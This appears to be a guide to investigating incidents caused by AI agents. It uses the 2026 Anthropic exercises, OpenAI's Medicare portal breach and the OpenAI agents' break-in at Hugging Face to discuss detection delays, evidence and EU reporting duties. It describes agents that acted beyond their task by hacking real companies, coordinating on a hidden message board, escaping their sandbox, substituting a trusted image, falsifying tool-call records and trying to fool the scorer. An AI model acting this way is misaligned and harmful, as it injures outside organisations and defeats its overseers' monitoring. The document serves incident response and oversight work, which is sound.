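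The wording of the question also matters. An agent asked "Why did you ignore the freeze?" may accept the premise that it knowingly broke the freeze and apologise, even if the instruction had dropped out of its input hours earlier. An employee can instead ask, "What instructions did you have about changes to this database?" and compare the answer with the saved input.

The investigator can test how much the agent's explanation of its tool calls adds to the transcript by giving the same transcript to another model, which made none of the calls, and asking it to explain them. If the other model's explanation is just as convincing, the agent's explanation adds little.

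The agent's account is still useful as a lead. If the agent mentions deleting a second table, the employee should check that table at once. Before asking the agent what it did, she should save the trace and turn off the agent's tools. She should ask before the session closes and its context is lost. Each claim then needs support from a record that the agent didn't write.

The model's reasoning during the run is better evidence than a later explanation, because it existed before anyone asked about the damage. In Anthropic's incident with the Python package index PyPI, Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that uploading a malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026. A later statement that the model hadn't known PyPI was real would have left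 out that it had considered that possibility and dismissed it.

The reasoning was still factually wrong, because the library was real. Reasoning can also omit what influenced an action. Investigators can use it to see which possibilities the model wrote down, but they need the network records to determine what the model reached.

### Finding the extent

Confirming one harmful run is a reason to read every other run of the same exercise, because any of them could have gone the same way. In Anthropic's search, four of the six harmful runs used the same exercise and affected the same organisation. The exercise's fictional company shared its name with a real website, and the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, it attacked the real company and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred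 rows of production data.

The search may have to go beyond the operator's own records. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular, which supplied the exercises, about the incidents. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the public internet because of a misconfiguration. In one test, the fictional target again shared its name with a real domain. A supplier that learns of a fault through one customer can check all its customers' runs, which no single customer could do.

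The shop can search for similar sessions by cause and by effect. Suppose a search for the hidden instruction's wording finds 12 sessions, and a search of the sent mail for the outsider's address finds 10, most of which disclosed only one customer's details. Eight sessions appear in both lists.

The first search found eight of the ten sessions in the second list, or 80 percent. If it also found 80 percent of all affected sessions, there are about 15:

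total ≈ first list × second list ÷ sessions in both = 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

The two lists contain 14 different sessions, so about one is probably still missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The calculation assumes that the two searches miss sessions independently. If both searches use the same incomplete trace, they will miss the same sessions, and the estimate will be too low. The attacker may also have used both different wording and a different address in some sessions, which neither search could find.

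An incident can spread through credentials to systems that the agent never targeted. A security company's malware scanner was one of the systems that ran the package from Mythos 5. The package's code sent the company's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up, and the model used them to enter more of the company's infrastructure. The model had no information about the company when it uploaded the package. An investigator who listed only the exercise's intended targets would have missed the company.

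The shop should therefore list every password and key that the agent used or could have read, including any in files it opened. For each one, the employee finds out what it unlocks and when the agent first had access to it. She then replaces it and searches the logs for every use since that first access. Replacing a key doesn't remove an account or forwarding rule that somebody created with the old one, so she has to check for those separately.

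An inquiry should also cover failed attempts. In Anthropic's remaining incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application through an exposed debug page and a flaw in the application's handling of database queries. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped. The other targets may have suffered no harm, but investigators could check their logs to see whether any attempt went further than Anthropic recorded.

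### Asking the people affected

An operator's records show what the agent sent and received, but not what happened inside somebody else's system, so the operator has to ask other people about that. The shop could ask the customers whose details were in the file whether they have received suspicious messages. It could also write to the owner of the outside address, though the owner is unlikely to help if they stole the file.

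A useful notice gives exact times with the time zone, the network addresses the agent used, the requests it made and the files it obtained. The other organisation can then search its own logs, even if it had noticed nothing. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and as of 30 July Anthropic had not managed to reach the third.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had assigned it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The article gives times in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

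| Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m.: the agent enters the portal | |
| By 12 August: OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 days |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m.: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 29 days |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m.: the agency's staff find the email | 35.5 hours |
| 15 September: they confirm the vulnerability | 4 days |

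OpenAI discovered the break-in from its own record of the run. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company found it while looking for misaligned model activity. According to Information Age, that review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The portal's owner had not noticed the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the investigation would also examine why government systems failed to detect the breach.

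More than half of the 88 days passed before OpenAI knew about the incident. Faster monitoring could have shortened that period, but not the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email. ITPro reports that the company attributed that gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

OpenAI could have sent Services Australia an early warning marked as provisional and kept reviewing its runs while the agency checked its own system. The agency controlled the server and confirmed the vulnerability within five days of the email, even though nobody read it for a day and a half and a weekend followed. Checking before sending a warning has some merit, because a false warning wastes the recipient's time and may damage trust in later ones, but server logs from June might have expired during the delay.

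OpenAI added to the delay by writing to an address that the agency uses for security tips from the public and checks once a day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. An operator that has broken into another organisation's system should telephone that organisation's security team and confirm that somebody has read the notice.

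According to OpenAI's email, the model had found a way to run its own commands on the server from the portal's public page, without logging in. It read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

OpenAI's record of the agent's requests and the server's replies is good evidence of what the agent read. Only the server's own records could show whether anyone else had used the same vulnerability before the agency closed it. The known extent of the incident grew after the first finding. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* listed three other government bodies as possibly affected, and Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that at least four accesses to Australian government sites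 were known in September.

In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitored models in real time during tests. An alarm goes off if they use the internet unexpectedly. According to Infobae, he said this allowed OpenAI to notify the government of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. That would be much faster than 83 days, though the 48-hour figure comes from the company.

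At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. This result is reliable only if the search had high recall, meaning that it would have found most similar cases if there were any in those records.

The Australian government has since accepted recommendations that would require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The government's announcement did not set deadlines or penalties, or define when a model counts as out of control, according to Infobae.

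### When EU law requires a report

Operators in the European Union already have reporting duties, most of which depend on the harm, whether or not an agent caused it. The table lists the main duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, and the NIS2 directive covers the cybersecurity of important services.

| Law | Who must report | When | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
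| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation responsible for the data, to its data protection authority | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| GDPR, Article 34 | The same organisation, to the people affected | A breach likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services | A significant incident | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report a month later |
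| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk AI system | A serious incident | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55 | The provider of a general-purpose model that the Act classes as a systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay |

The important deadline for the shop is the GDPR's, which requires it to report a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. European data protection authorities consider an organisation aware once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised. Advertisements sent to ten planted addresses are probably enough evidence for that, even though the employee doesn't yet know which session leaked the list. If she becomes reasonably certain at 6 p.m. on Monday, the shop has until 6 p.m. on Thursday to report what it knows, and it can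 add the rest later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the period to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches, so operators should check which rule is in force.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 probably doesn't apply to the shop's agent, which is not a high-risk system. The Act's main rules for high-risk systems are also not yet in force.

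An organisation that uses a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, will have to immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities, if it identifies a serious incident. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, Article 73 forbids it to alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that quickly replaces a faulty model or rewrites its instructions could therefore destroy evidence and break the law.

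## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI hadn't told the agents to do this and didn't connect them with the break-in until 20 July. Its staff had seen effects of the same behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in, so the incident is a good test of the methods described so far.

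The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. To install software, it used a package server, an internal machine that fetched software from the internet and stored copies. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

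A list of effects based on the package server's permissions would have included two that mattered in this incident. Agents could write to the server as well as read from it, so one agent could leave something for another. The server could also reach the internet, so an agent that controlled the server's requests could too.

### Eight signals

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, which gives most of the dates below.

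| Date | What was visible | How people read it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | A note on the package server in which one agent asked others for a file | Nobody is known to have seen it at the time | Nothing |
| About 26 May | Notes between agents, and internet access that the rules did not allow | An internal team saw both, but OpenAI doesn't describe its assessment | No action that OpenAI reports |
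| 27 June | An alert about a port sweep, a search for machines and services that respond on a network | Activity from an ExploitGym run that used the package server as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 July | The package server stopped working | An outage | Staff began to restore it |
| 5 July | An unauthorised account, add-ons that could run commands, and changed settings | An intrusion into one server | Staff took the server offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
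| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in by unknown AI agents | An incident at a supplier | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual identity-related calls linked to the package server | Unexpected behaviour in an ExploitGym run, with no known link to Hugging Face | Staff began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI | Possibly the same incident that Hugging Face was investigating | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |

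The agents wrote the first notes without exploiting a security flaw. OpenAI had given many runs the same login for the package server, and the agents used it to build the message board. Checking the server's contents could have revealed the notes, because a note requesting a missing file isn't a software package.

The team that saw the notes in late May had evidence of two broken rules, since the agents were supposed to work separately and without open internet access. A commentary on LessWrong, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, claims that OpenAI staff saw the message board several times and decided not to halt work or tell their superiors. OpenAI doesn't go that far in its own account, but it acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered.

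The agents had already created a repository on Hugging Face on 26 May, using login tokens that other people had exposed on the internet. This happened in an unrelated research run, and OpenAI found no evidence connecting it to the July break-in. But an agent had written to another company's platform without permission, which was a reason to examine other runs with the same kind of access.

The alert of 27 June was the best opportunity to prevent the break-in, which began two weeks later. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised the message board, but they mistakenly let the run continue. The decision may have seemed reasonable because port sweeps are normal in a hacking exercise. However, identifying the program that caused an alert doesn't establish that its actions were allowed. Responders could have checked this separately with a simple rule to stop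 any run that scanned machines other than its assigned target.

### Repairing the effect but not the failure mode

On 5 July, responders treated the intrusion as a security problem on one server. They preserved the server's storage, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights. The rebuilt server no longer contained the message board. OpenAI told JFrog, the software's developer, on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

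Early results seemed to support this. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. Just after midnight on 8 July, an agent succeeded by another method. By that afternoon, agents were leaving messages again, this time in folder names.

The outage, the unauthorised account and the internet access were effects of the same failure mode, in which agents stuck on a task looked for help outside their permitted tools and shared whatever they found. Closing one route did not change this behaviour, so it continued as soon as the agents found another.

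OpenAI's later analysis supports this explanation. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could spend longer reasoning also joined the board more often.

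An operator could use this pattern to choose which sessions to read. OpenAI could have started with long runs on tasks that no model had solved, instead of sampling at random. After the rebuild, it could also have given a few agents impossible tasks and checked what they wrote to the new server, since repeating only the old attack would not have revealed the new method.

The board's rapid growth offered another way to detect it. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices to examine the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the first message on the main board appeared late on 8 July and that 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours of it. Eventually about 1,200 agents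 posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

By 20 July, the part of the server that held the board contained about 20 million entries, of which around 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. Wijk and colleagues believe that more than 90 percent of the rest were related to cheating on cyber tasks, and their impression was that fewer than 5 percent came from ordinary use. A language model chose the sample behind the first estimate, so the exact shares are uncertain. Even so, a program that compared new entries with the names of known packages should have found the problem without analysing the content of any messages.

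### The substituted software image

One attack on OpenAI's own systems appears to have caused no further harm. From 9 July, agents tried to replace a trusted software image, a ready-made package from which a computer starts a program. They got the package server to store their own image under the trusted name, so any test machine that later requested the trusted image could have received and run theirs instead.

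OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload had fetched or run the image, so this was apparently a near miss. Wijk and colleagues found the same aim in the agents' messages. The agents had built easier versions of their target programs and wanted the evaluation to load them, but the investigators never saw this succeed.

Nothing would have stopped working while the false image was on the server, so nobody would have complained. An operator could have detected it by regularly comparing each stored image's fingerprint with the one its publisher lists. To establish that nobody used the image, the operator would need complete records of which machines had requested it. A finding of "no evidence" of use is only as reliable as those records, and agents later gained administrator access to parts of the same environment.

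### How Hugging Face detected the break-in

Hugging Face's staff didn't know that OpenAI was running the agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company used a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security records. The system detected the break-in by connecting several signals, as no single alert revealed it.

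The company doesn't list those signals, but an invented example shows why combining them helps. Suppose a platform has 1,000 servers, and each day 1 percent of them make an unusual network connection, 1 percent start an unfamiliar program and 1 percent use a credential in a new way. Separate alerts would produce 30 warnings a day. If the three events are independent, an alert that requires all three on the same server on the same day would produce a false alarm about once in 1,000 days. An intruder who takes over a server may well cause all three within an hour. An ordinary software update may also cause all three, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice.

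According to OpenAI, a Hugging Face production server first disclosed internal credentials at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face shut the agents out on Monday. The last action it reconstructed was at 14:14 UTC that day, about 58 hours after the first disclosure. Hugging Face hasn't given an exact time for the first alert. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have slowed its response.

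The attack had weakened before Hugging Face blocked it. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time, around 01:30 on 12 July, but they don't know why. Hugging Face's response ended only the remaining activity.

### Reconstructing about 17,600 actions

The agents had used a machine outside both companies as their base, a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had made accessible from the internet. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from this machine. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary of how it used the logs.

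Investigators first matched the recovered entries to commands that the agents had run, then compared those commands with Hugging Face's own platform logs. The agents had encrypted much of the material they sent, but the investigators deciphered most of it with the help of a language model. They recovered about 17,600 actions dating from 9 to 13 July and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. Daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that 7,677 of the actions, or 44 percent, took place on 11 July.

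The reconstruction was much stronger because it used two sets of records. The agents' logs contained commands that Hugging Face could not have seen from its own servers, and investigators could use the platform logs to confirm which of those commands had an effect there. The total is a minimum because it includes only the actions investigators recovered. It also includes earlier activity on the outside machine, so it isn't a count of separate attacks on Hugging Face.

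Hugging Face used a language model for its initial analysis of more than 17,000 events. The analysis took hours, and the company estimates that it would normally have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety systems blocked analysis of the attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials and other evidence inside the company. Operators who expect to use a language model in an investigation should therefore check beforehand that it will process material such as attack commands.

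The reconstruction helped distinguish the harm the agents attempted from the harm they caused. Hugging Face concluded that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the benchmark's tasks and solutions. The agents also read some operational records of search queries. The damage to Hugging Face's own systems was wider. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

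### Connecting the two investigations

Hugging Face's announcement described a swarm of agents that appeared to run on a harness for security research, which was a useful clue. Only 11 days earlier, OpenAI had found agents from a hacking evaluation inside its own package server. But it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI could have searched its outgoing traffic for connections to Hugging Face, though this would have been easier if the announcement had included network addresses or exact times.

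The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. While investigating it, OpenAI found that agents had stored files in somebody else's account at an outside storage service. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to replace them, but it had already replaced two in response to the break-in on its own systems. Willison, a software developer who reconstructed the events from a talk by OpenAI, points out that this was how OpenAI learned of its agents' role.

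The matching credentials weren't conclusive by themselves, because some of the tokens the agents used had been public and an unrelated thief could have found them too. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. The three matches together made coincidence very unlikely.

The agents remained active while OpenAI investigated the alert of 19 July. At 14:43, they read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud storage system. At 15:59, they gained full control of a machine underneath the package server, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

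### The delays

Different starting points give very different delays, so it helps to list them separately.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First known file written by agents, 20 April | Identity-call alert, 19 July | 90 days |
| First note between agents, 12 May | Identity-call alert, 19 July | 68 days |
| A team sees the notes, about 26 May | Identity-call alert, 19 July | About 54 days |
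| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | Recognition of the link to Hugging Face, 20 July | 23 days |
| Unauthorised accounts found, 5 July | Recognition, 20 July | 15 days |
| First production server discloses credentials, 11 July | Identity-call alert, 19 July | 8 days |
| Identity-call alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Staff begin stopping the runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The July alert came 68 days after the first note. Somebody saw the message board about 14 days after that note, and the remaining 54 or so days made up almost 80 percent of the delay. Faster detection of the first note would have shortened the first period, but the length of the second depended on whether staff understood what they had seen and told people who could stop the runs.

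The 23 days after the port-sweep alert show that problem more clearly. Software detected the activity, and people investigated it and correctly identified its source, but they didn't recognise that the same behaviour could lead to a break-in at another company. They also knew about the message board, but that information didn't reach the leaders who handled the outage eight days later.

The first public estimates of the detection delay were much shorter. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI’s loss of control* describes a Reuters timeline that began with escape attempts on 9 July, which implied a delay of at least a week. The later discovery of notes from May moved the start back by about two months. Operators should therefore recalculate the delay when an investigation finds earlier activity.

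Hugging Face's 58 hours and OpenAI's 68 days measure different things. Hugging Face had to recognise a break-in to its production systems, while OpenAI had to notice misuse among agents whose assigned task was hacking. The intrusion into OpenAI's package server is a closer comparison to the Hugging Face break-in. Agents gained administrator rights on the server on 26 June, and responders found the unauthorised access about nine days later, on 5 July.

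### OpenAI's report and the independent investigation

OpenAI published its report on the same day as the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages. The longer report covers a much narrower period.

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 20 April to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all transcripts from 7 July onward |
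| Main subject | The intrusions, the company's response and its planned changes | The agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation |
| Evidence | Internal systems, model records and exchanges with other companies | About 1,300 transcripts, the main message board and interviews with nine researchers |
| Outside checks | Advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings | The investigators did not check OpenAI's report |

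OpenAI chose the period that the independent investigation covered, which excluded the notes in May, the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and the response to the alert of 19 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, its investigation or its planned repairs. The evidence for the longest delays therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's account. The investigators did see one transcript from before that period, in which an agent discovered a message board on 26 June, so they could confirm that one existed by then.

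The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, apart from the removals they mention, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of known intrusion steps. It later expanded their access by searching for all runs that had interacted with the main message board, and found 1,196. To test how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the board's activity from 7 to 13 July.

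Nobody could read all of this material in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse much of it. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked samples by hand but expect that some mistakes remain.

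The reports disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find solutions to the benchmark, and Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already worked out how to produce the correct flag but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

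OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published alongside the report, partly supports the investigators. It says agents often kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the flag because they were worried that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked this. A search limited to stolen answers would miss agents that were trying to examine or deceive the scorer.

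The two reports also disagree about the transcripts. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none of them affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, in which an agent had made the record of a tool call differ from what happened. All of these cases were small tests, and the agents' preparations were visible in the same transcripts. OpenAI may be referring to different logs or to a narrower kind of tampering, but neither report resolves the discrepancy.

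Until someone resolves this, an operator should assume that a capable agent might falsify part of its own trace. A separate record of the programs that ran would help expose such falsification, as it did in the earlier tests of altered agent records. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents in this incident tried to deceive human reviewers. The agents wrote openly about their plans to deceive the automatic scorer, and an agent that hid such plans could be harder to catch.

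### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many models before the incident, but not in these evaluations. It claims its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The recorded events make that timing plausible.

| Event | Time before the first Hugging Face server disclosed credentials |
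|---|---|
| An agent reaches the internet through the rebuilt package server | 77 hours |
| Agents start the main message board | About 54 hours |
| Agents run code in the sandbox of a Modal customer | 44 hours |
| Agents first store files in a stranger's account | 34 hours |
| An agent shares exposed Hugging Face credentials with the others | 19 hours |

A monitor that recognised any of the first four events would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face break-in. The agents' reasoning also contained clear evidence of misuse, including statements that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. But an alert 25 hours before that break-in would have come after the agents had entered the Modal customer's sandbox and used the stranger's storage account.

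The claim is also weaker than a successful test on new incidents would be. OpenAI acknowledges that it improved the monitor's ability to find these types of behaviour for its review, after learning what had happened, so the monitor should do well on this incident. OpenAI hasn't published the monitor's recall on unfamiliar cases or its false-alarm rate. It has also reported that the reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor.

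False alarms might not have been a serious problem during the incident. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. Suppose 1,200 of 20,000 agents used the message board, and a monitor had 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-alarm rate. It would raise 1,080 true alerts and 188 false ones, for a precision of 85 percent. In a week with 20,000 agents and no misuse, the same monitor would raise 200 alerts, all of them false. Staff used to false alerts might dismiss the next real one.

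The port-sweep alert came two weeks before the break-in, but the run continued. An alert would have prevented the break-in only if somebody had acted on it, so OpenAI's new rules for responding to alerts may matter more than the improved monitor.

OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitor detects worrying activity. The most serious alerts page responders at any hour, and they can stop the experiment. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, and its long-term goal is fully automatic shutdown in severe cases.

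These rules reverse the decision that staff made in June, when a run could continue unless somebody found a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the same limits, responders to the 19 July alert would have paused the runs by about 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rules might still have failed on 27 June if staff had put the port sweep in a less serious category. OpenAI is now writing severity criteria that will cover unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around security boundaries.

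OpenAI now also requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluations that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the same class as Astra, it requires this monitoring whenever they use tools. OpenAI is also adding sensors on its computers, decoys that should reveal intruders, and controls that can stop all runs of a chosen task or type of agent. The sensors and decoys could detect misuse that reasoning monitoring misses.

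The time limits are targets, and OpenAI hasn't yet published how often it meets them. Even a notification within 30 minutes can be too late. On 11 July, the agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board, where hundreds of other agents could read them, 26 minutes after a server first disclosed them. If that disclosure had been the first sign of trouble, a notification that took 30 minutes would have arrived four minutes after the post.
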